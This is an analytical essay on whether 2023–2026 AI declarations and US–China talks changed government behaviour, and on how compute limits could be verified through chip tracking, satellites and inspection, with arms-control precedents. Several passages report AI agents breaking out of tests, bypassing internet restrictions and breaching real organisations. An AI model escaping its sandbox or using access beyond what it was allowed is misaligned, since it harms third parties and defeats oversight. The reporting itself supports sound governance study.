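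The commitments in the American declaration on military AI matched existing US policy. The Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in January 2023, and the State Department launched the declaration three weeks later. The directive already required testing, senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American compliance is therefore poor evidence that the declaration worked. An endorsing state that had no such rules in 2023 and wrote some afterwards would provide better evidence.

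The Lima statement also repeated American policy, since the United States had said in 2022 that a human would stay involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. But China had not said so publicly before, and in 2024 both governments included the promise in their own accounts of the meeting, which gives critics a specific sentence to quote. It is unknown whether the promise changed Chinese plans. No leader has an obvious interest in letting software start a nuclear war, and neither side can inspect the other's command system.

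Russia has not joined that promise. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin could have extended it when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but their declaration did not mention AI. Its four short points, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), included a reaffirmation that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and a plan for a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

The Finnish-Norwegian text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), goes further on frontier AI than most declarations. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it at the United Nations on 21 September. It lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks, and governments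 to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders' call mostly asks others to act. A company can test its own models, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass such laws at home. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and starts no global testing regime. The original signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, the governments with the most control over leading developers. The call fits the prediction for countries without a frontier developer fairly well.

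Several of the same governments had just supported a declaration with the opposite aim. At a meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, every member of the G20 group of large economies, including China and Russia, endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that under these non-binding guidelines, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, and consider the cost of delaying new products. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

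Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye backed both texts within weeks. A lawyer could reconcile them by reading the principles as advice about national regulators only. But a foreign government can learn little from either signature about whether Germany would accept a new AI authority, because signing required almost nothing of Germany.

### A Coruña, February 2026

Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which relies on Reuters, reports that 35 of the more than 80 countries at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration of weak principles on military AI. The text would have kept humans accountable for AI-driven weapons, required clear command structures and encouraged states to be open about their oversight "where possible". Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among the signatories.

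Officials gave two reasons for the low number. Many governments hesitated because relations between Washington and its European allies were strained. They also feared that limiting themselves would leave them behind rivals who had accepted fewer constraints. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a prisoner's dilemma.

The fear of falling behind is odd, because the text has no legal force and a state could have signed it and then ignored it. Some of the states that stayed out may have expected the principles to matter later, for instance when a parliament or an ally asked why a new weapon did not meet them. If so, their refusal is indirect evidence that declarations carry some weight. But the strained alliance offers a simpler explanation, since many smaller states may just have preferred not to sign something the United States had rejected.

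Ukraine is the most interesting signatory because it is fighting a war in which both sides use many drones, and it has a strong reason to let software find targets when jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot. If Ukraine gave up or delayed an effective autonomous weapon and cited the principles, it would clearly be acting against its interests. It can probably keep a human accountable without doing either, since a commander can be accountable for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Ukraine could also use the wording "where possible" to keep almost everything about its oversight secret during the war.

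### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, US President Trump announced an agreement with six companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is more like a company pledge than a declaration between states, but Trump signed it, and other governments could take it as a sign of what Washington would require. According to Nautilus, the other signatories were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia.

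The Associated Press reported that the one-page accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Critics objected mainly to what the accord leaves out. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that it lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI regulation, noted that it does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, summarised it as companies asking to be trusted after agreeing among themselves not to be regulated. He also noted that it does not mention slowing development, which some of the same executives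 had called for two weeks earlier.

An auditor could still do some good. If the auditor reports that a company lacks a control it claimed to have, the board can't easily ignore the report, and a journalist may eventually obtain it. American law also forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a regulator might sue a company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce, because a company can call almost any control robust.

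The accord shows no change in what the state does. Trump's government already opposed mandatory licensing, and a voluntary agreement let it respond to public alarm without giving up that position. The accord was also not the first promise of outside scrutiny. Amodei had proposed permanent evaluators inside the companies in mid-September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had committed to the same. Those two companies probably promised less in the accord than they had already offered, though the other four may have promised something new.

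### Washington and Beijing since May

If a declaration could slow a race between the United States and China, the effect would most likely show in the two governments' own talks. They held such talks once before, under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had once treated climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, focused on security and the risks of the technology. A government that values a dialogue for the goodwill it produces can count each meeting as a success even if nothing changes in AI labs.

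Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. After Xi visited Washington in September, two US–China texts came out a day apart. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
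| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two governments' accounts match in substance, so both had publicly accepted the same commitments. However, they use different names, even though the White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows how quickly two governments can diverge on what they agreed when they publish separate accounts instead of signing one text.

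The incident channel could help if AI agents attacked another country by accident. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such agents had attacked a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have suspected American intelligence. A quick message saying that the attack was an accident, and explaining how to stop it, could prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so to be believed, the message would need to include technical details that only an honest government would hand over, such as the addresses of the machines the agents were using.

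So far the United States and China have said little about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would trigger it or what each side would tell the other. Eight weeks later the plan sounded weaker. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, whose scope remained unclear. Some people have compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which moved faster. The US and Soviet governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 that specified the cables and terminals, and the line was working about ten weeks later.

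In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency. They make a reasonable case for starting with a step as small as the AI safety channel. But agreeing to one channel is not enough to build that habit, and the two countries' military contacts show how long it can take. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Their officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Yet a memorandum on preventing accidents remained unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to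 The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Before the November meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have been a real change, because officials who describe how they test a model also reveal something about what it can do, and neither government has an obvious interest in telling its rival.

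After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent highlighted a different result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports a narrower version from him, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

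The broad version requires a human to take part in any military decision that AI makes, so a drone could not select and attack a target alone. The narrow version requires a human only in the launch of a major operation, so a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to software. Either side would give up almost nothing by accepting the narrow version, because hardly any commander would want a machine to start a war unasked.

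China described the conversation in broader and vaguer terms. Rediff (2026) cites Xinhua's account, in which Xi proposed to Trump that they cooperate against AI's security risks and keep the technology "under human control". The passage does not mention military decisions or say that Trump and Xi reached an agreement. Xi may well have accepted what Bessent described, but a Chinese critic who wanted to hold the army to it could quote only an American official's television interview. The Lima promise, by contrast, appears in both governments' accounts.

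The understanding would pass the test if the US or Chinese military changed a policy or practice because of it. For example, the Pentagon could rewrite Directive 3000.09 to require a human decision before each attack, or China could publish a comparable rule for its own forces. Two weeks is too soon to expect either. Bessent said competition between the two countries would continue unaffected.

### The chip rules of 16 November

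Export policy is clearer evidence, because the American government changed it during these talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Earlier rules had restricted direct sales, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in data centres in other countries. The new measures were meant to stop this. The next day, China threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

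This outcome was predictable from American interests before any dialogue began. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already said he saw no reason to ease chip controls when the G20 ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles in September. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them because China wanted to develop its own. So neither side had moved towards depending on the other, as a serious plan for joint limits might eventually require.

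The dialogue may have kept the quarrel from getting worse. China's account of the meeting left out the chip restrictions, and the leaders met on friendly terms three days after a measure that might once have led Beijing to cancel. This doesn't show that either government would train smaller models or spend less on AI, and the friendly tone may have had more to do with trade. The two countries had agreed to extend a tariff truce until 10 January 2027 and to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, which gave both leaders a reason to avoid a public argument.

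Chinese officials seem aware that the announcements need to be followed by action. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), Xi told Trump that stable relations depended on carrying out what they had agreed, and the two sides decided to draw up an action plan. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the summits should be judged by whether they produced working arrangements. An AI channel with named officials, a list of reportable incidents and a practice drill would be such an arrangement.

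The next opportunity is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026) at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Trump and Xi are due to meet there for the fourth time this year, and leaders are due to adopt the Carolina Principles. The three American priorities for the summit include AI innovation and reducing regulatory burdens (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *G20*, 2026). If the leaders adopt the principles as drafted, the large economies' most widely supported statement on AI this year will discourage the creation of new regulators.

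### Safety institutes and shared science

The best evidence that AI declarations have had an effect comes from the first summit on frontier AI, held at Bletchley. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit. Japan opened one in February 2024, Singapore in May, and South Korea and Canada in November. These government bodies hire technical staff to test models for dangerous abilities. In late 2024, the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which no government had been able to do two years earlier.

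Not all of this came from Bletchley. Britain turned an AI taskforce into its institute, and had given that taskforce £100 million months before the summit, so the spending followed an earlier plan. The American institute grew out of a wider executive order that Biden signed two days before the meeting. The summit more likely influenced the institutes in Asia and Canada, because those governments were copying a model it had made prominent. They also joined a network that let small institutes share methods with larger ones, which made a small institute more worthwhile.

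A sceptic could say that testing also suits a government that wants to race ahead in AI. Officials who know which models can help hackers can protect their own systems and use those abilities against others. Testing may even speed up deployment by reassuring customers. The institutes can therefore be useful without restraining anyone, and they mostly depend on companies to give them access.

The aims of the AI safety institutes have also shifted with politics. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after it refused to sign the Paris declaration. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies survived, which counts in favour of Bletchley, because a government can drop a declaration more easily than it can close an office with staff, laboratory agreements and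 a budget.

Bletchley also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Experts nominated by about 30 countries, including China, advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The UN has since created its own scientific panel. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that this panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control in September, and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged people at frontier laboratories to engage with it.

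Reports like these could make the trust game between the two powers easier, because a text written by experts from both countries might bring their leaders' beliefs about the danger closer together. There is little evidence that this has happened. The United States declined to back the second edition of Bengio's report and voted against appointing the UN panel's members. Trump has called the fear of human extinction through AI a "hoax", according to Nautilus.

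Companies may have changed more than governments did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. They would describe which risks they considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such documents. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. The timing is hard to explain without the promise. Unlike the broader declarations, it had a deadline and called for a specific document, so anyone could see who was late.

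### Who has slowed down

There is no public record of any government in the table citing a declaration as its reason for capping a training run or cancelling a military AI project. Most signatories have no frontier project to cancel. The United States and China do, but neither has announced a reduction. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

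Nothing in AI spending or chip policy since the Bletchley Declaration resembles the abrupt halt in nuclear testing that followed the moratorium of 1958. A government might still have dropped a plan without outsiders knowing.

American officials have held back frontier AI at least twice in 2026, with the June order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models and with the November chip rules. Neither measure limited what American companies could train. If the chip rules work, they will slow development in China, so the clearest case this year of a government slowing frontier AI is an American attempt to slow a rival country.

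The companies did stop some of their own work in 2026, and the order of events suggests that accidents were the cause. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training it used to prepare its latest models for release, and it held its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. No new declaration on frontier AI came out between the Hugging Face attack and these announcements.

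It is harder to tell whether declarations influenced the September pauses, which came in the same fortnight as the Finnish-Norwegian call and the White House accord. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. Two news agencies linked this to accidents, though to different ones. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September, a day before the call, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. According to Nautilus, OpenAI also said in the week of the accord that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

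The same accidents probably also led to the declarations. Stubb, Støre and their co-signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining access to real-world systems. The leaders who signed a text in September and the company that stopped training in the same week were reacting to the same news, so the timing does not show that the text caused the company to stop.

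Public promises may still have had an earlier, indirect influence. In August OpenAI restricted internal work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI published the first version of that framework in December 2023, weeks after the British government had asked developers to set out their safety policies for the Bletchley summit. The company was already working on it, so the summit deserves at most some of the credit. But a threshold written down in advance makes it harder for managers to decide that the danger is acceptable when a product is nearly ready.

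Anthropic's case suggests that accidents influence a company's decision to pause more than its promises do. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate, so that the pledge no longer applied if the company lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It still paused some of its work that summer. A company whose software is breaking into other people's computers has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits and the loss of customers.

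Those reasons weaken once the immediate problem seems fixed, and the company decides when that is. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing the pause, and it didn't need anyone's permission. A rival developer or foreign government that wanted to match the pause would also have had to take OpenAI's word that it had stopped.

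## Whether a breach could be detected

A rival could take OpenAI's word for a pause of a few weeks at little risk. A government that stopped its own large training runs for years would want proof that other countries had stopped too. How strong that proof must be depends mostly on how long a violation could go undetected.

### How late is too late

Suppose two states repeat the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In each period, each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4. One state starts to race in secret, the other finds out after *k* periods, and both race from then on. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. At *d* = 0.8, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 8 now.

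A state that always keeps the limit gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats gets 4 for *k* periods, worth 4(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*), and 1 in every later period, worth *d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*). Multiplying everything by 1 − *d* shows that restraint is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏ

This simplifies to *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/3. At *d* = 0.8, restraint is worth 15 in total. Cheating is worth 13.9 if it stays hidden for four periods and 15.1 if hidden for five, so the agreement holds if detection takes four periods but not if it takes five.

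How long inspectors have to find a breach depends on how impatient the government is. If it gives next year 0.8 of the weight it gives this year, they have more than four years. If it is so afraid of falling behind that it gives next month only 0.8 of the weight it gives this month, they have less than five months, and a large training run could be over by then.

Inspectors can't promise to find a breach on a set date. If they have the same chance of finding it in every period, a similar calculation shows that this chance must be at least (1 − *d*)/(2*d*) to deter a breach, which is one in eight at *d* = 0.8. Fairly weak surveillance can therefore deter a patient government, because the government might be caught in the first year.

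This all assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Suppose instead that three periods of undetected racing win a lead nobody can reverse, so the cheat gets 4 in every period forever. If nobody finds out in those three periods, cheating is worth 4/(1 − *d*), which is more than 3/(1 − *d*) for any *d*, and discovery in the fourth period comes too late to change that. A one-in-eight chance of discovery per period would no longer be enough to deter cheating, because the project would finish undetected about two-thirds of the time.

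*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) shows that a deal is still possible in principle when arming is fast and decisive. If monitoring were perfect and exposed no other secrets, each state would see a breach by the other as soon as it began. They would then be in the same position as without the agreement, except that they would have saved the cost of racing until then. The main model lets only one state arm, but an appendix extends the results to two. For AI, the argument requires the state that complied to keep enough chips and staff to restart at once.

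The delay also includes the time a government takes to act on what it knows. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, a breach that analysts spotted in a month could go unanswered for years.

### Proposals since 2023

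Many current proposals build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which set out a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data and settings. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips and compare their saved copies with the transcripts. If a forbidden run had used 1% of a company's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

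Shavit called this a high-level design with unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already on the market, many without the security features the scheme needed, and governments might not be able to find them.

Two long surveys followed in July 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It divides verification into checking that declared work is what the developer says it is and checking that there is no undeclared work. A sensible cheat will exploit the weaker check, so excellent monitoring of declared sites achieves little if a state can hide another site.

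*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a survey led from the University of Oxford, judges that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules cover secret military work. The five-year estimate depends on governments paying for the verification equipment and agreeing to install it.

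### Counting chips and finding buildings

A chip register would follow each AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre. If 5,000 chips left a factory and only 4,000 reached registered sites, inspectors would know to look for the other 1,000. Production is easy to monitor because so few companies are involved. They include TSMC, ASML and the only three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that governments could halt production at any plant they couldn't track.

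The main weakness of an international chip register would be the chips sold before it began. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for very large sites. Tracking of new chips could start with existing methods, but there is no international register yet.

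Satellites can search for data centres without anyone's permission. The most useful sign is cooling equipment, because a data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a small building. Smaller sites use equipment that is also common on hospitals and hotels. In one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, software analysing satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

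The last two columns of this table give the time each cluster would need at the H100's full rated speed. Real training runs usually take two or three times as long.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What is visible outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | 12 days | 32 years |
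| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large industrial site | 3 hours | 117 days |

The chance of detecting a breach therefore depends heavily on the compute threshold. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in under two weeks without looking unusual from above. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to police, because a violator would need either a site that satellites can usually find or a smaller one kept secret for years. But it would also permit any dangerous model that needed less compute.

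These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. A government could put a cluster underground or inside a factory that already gives off a lot of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. Its 10-megawatt limit comes from one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

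Electricity records can help identify a data centre if the power company cooperates. A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, while an office uses much less after people go home. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run continuously, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A state running a secret project could also give its own power company false figures or generate the electricity on site. Power records are therefore better for checking a suspicious building than for finding one in a hostile country.

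### Checking what known chips do

On-site inspectors can count chips, install tamper-proof cameras and make sure that machines meant to be off stay off. Inspection is the most readily available method for declared sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But inspectors can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is running a permitted model or training a forbidden one, since both use the same hardware. Where other checks leave doubt, inspectors can cut the power, which is crude but reliable.

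Inspectors can check an undeclared site only if they know where to look and can get in quickly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection. An AI treaty could copy that right, but no precedent shows that it works when one member openly accuses another.

Records from AI chips could show what the chips were doing when no inspector was watching. Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets a chip certify what program it ran without revealing the data. Inspectors could also install devices that record network traffic between chips, or meters that measure the chips' power use.

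A record made by the chip itself is harder to trust. An American inspector would have to believe that a Chinese chip had no hidden feature for falsifying its log, and a Chinese inspector would have to believe the same of an Nvidia chip. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They prefer external devices, which can use older and simpler electronics that both countries could build together or inspect. They think engineers might design and install such devices after only several months of focused work, though the cost and difficulty of installing them across the world's data centres are unknown. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round both kinds of device until researchers make substantial progress.

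Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would first hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the data, program and intermediate versions of the model without revealing them. Inspectors would later rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and check the results against those declared. A developer who had claimed to train a translation model while secretly training something else would have to invent a false history that passed these tests. Baker and colleagues treat detecting such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

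Repeating a run shows only that the declared work took place. Inspectors also have to compare the total compute of the declared work with what the chips could have done, using power meters or similar evidence. Even if that comparison were accurate to within 5%, a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000, enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. The comparison would work much better for a threshold a thousand times higher.

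### People who might talk

Whistleblowers can reveal a project that satellites and meters would miss, because they know what their colleagues are doing. A treaty could offer them money, secure ways to report, and asylum for their families. Scher points to the American financial regulator's scheme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could set up a similar scheme soon, without new technology.

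Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a breach when more people know about it. If each member of a project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a team of 500 would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one report that year, compared with 18% for a team of 20. The real chances could be much lower, because a state would also choose loyal staff and threaten their families. Automation makes detection harder still, because a project in which AI systems did most of the research would need fewer people.

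Inspectors could also interview researchers, and intelligence agencies could track hiring and chip rentals and intercept messages. These methods are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. They may also create disputes, because a government can't easily show evidence that would expose a spy, and other countries may not take its word.

### Small clusters and better algorithms

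A developer might avoid building a suspicious site by training one model across many small sites. A hundred shipping containers with 100 H100s each would have the same theoretical speed as a single 10,000-chip data centre. Moving data between distant sites slows training, but researchers keep finding methods that need less communication. Harack and colleagues assume that the slowdown will become small. If they are right, satellites will mainly help detect developers who choose not to scatter their chips, and tracking chips from the factory will become far more important.

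Better algorithms make a breach harder to detect every year. At the estimated rate mentioned earlier, the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 100,000 H100s four months to train today would need only 1,000 for the same period in a little over four years. The training site, which today would be a large industrial facility, could then be mistaken for a hospital's air conditioning.

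The draft treaty's research restrictions are meant to prevent this, but much of the research is very hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. He calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable", and even the draft treaty would let people own twice as many chips without monitoring.

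A ban could still slow this research. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so developers need bigger clusters to test them. Also, perhaps only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the technology. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold fall in the compute required would take about 40 years instead of four. Both assumptions are speculative, and a state that secretly automated its research could make up for many missing scientists.

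### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and nobody else has a right to inspect, so a breach can last a long time. A country that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries and broke it from the beginning. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but Western scientists disagreed about the evidence.

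Much clearer evidence came in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. With the payoffs used above, detection after 14 years would deter only a government that gave next year's payoffs at least 92% of the weight of this year's.

The lack of inspection may also have prolonged Soviet suspicions. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969 but had no accepted way to prove this. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured the old sites in December 1991.

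Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Both objections could apply to an AI treaty, because the equipment in a small computing cluster, like that in a biology laboratory, has many legitimate uses but can also be used for forbidden work.

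### Missiles with inspectors at the gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but many of the banned missiles were on vehicles that could move at night. The two governments therefore needed inspections to confirm that the old missiles were gone and that factories weren't making new ones.

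In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and at almost any missile-related site. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to a narrower design, in which each side would have continuous access to only one of the other's production sites. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

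This arrangement did not cover every possible violation, but both sides thought it was good enough. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Political change in Moscow also contributed to the agreement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval can lead states that expect to be deceived to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Mikhail Gorbachev's government fits that pattern. It decided that some of the Soviet military's objections to inspection were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country.

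The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, after the 13 years the treaty had provided for. American officials later said that Russia had begun secretly developing a forbidden cruise missile by the mid-2000s, which Russia denied. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty five years later. Relations between the two countries had also changed, so the end of inspections can't fully explain why the Soviet Union complied and Russia later did not. But an AI treaty whose inspections ended after 13 years would leave a similar gap in monitoring, and a country that wanted to cheat would probably have much more capable algorithms by then.

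Inspections can also stop while a treaty is still in force. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* records that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. An AI agreement would probably lose its inspectors in a crisis, when each government would most want to know what the other was training.

### When inspection reveals too much

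Coe and Vaynman argue that for an agreement to work, inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. The two countries may then keep arming even though an agreement would leave both better off.

Saddam Hussein had ended Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the offices and palaces that inspectors wanted to search held information about his personal security. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. In nuclear agreements, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a likely violation, and an AI treaty may need a similar rule. But a government that refused to open an AI data centre might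 be protecting its spies or military plans rather than hiding a forbidden training run.

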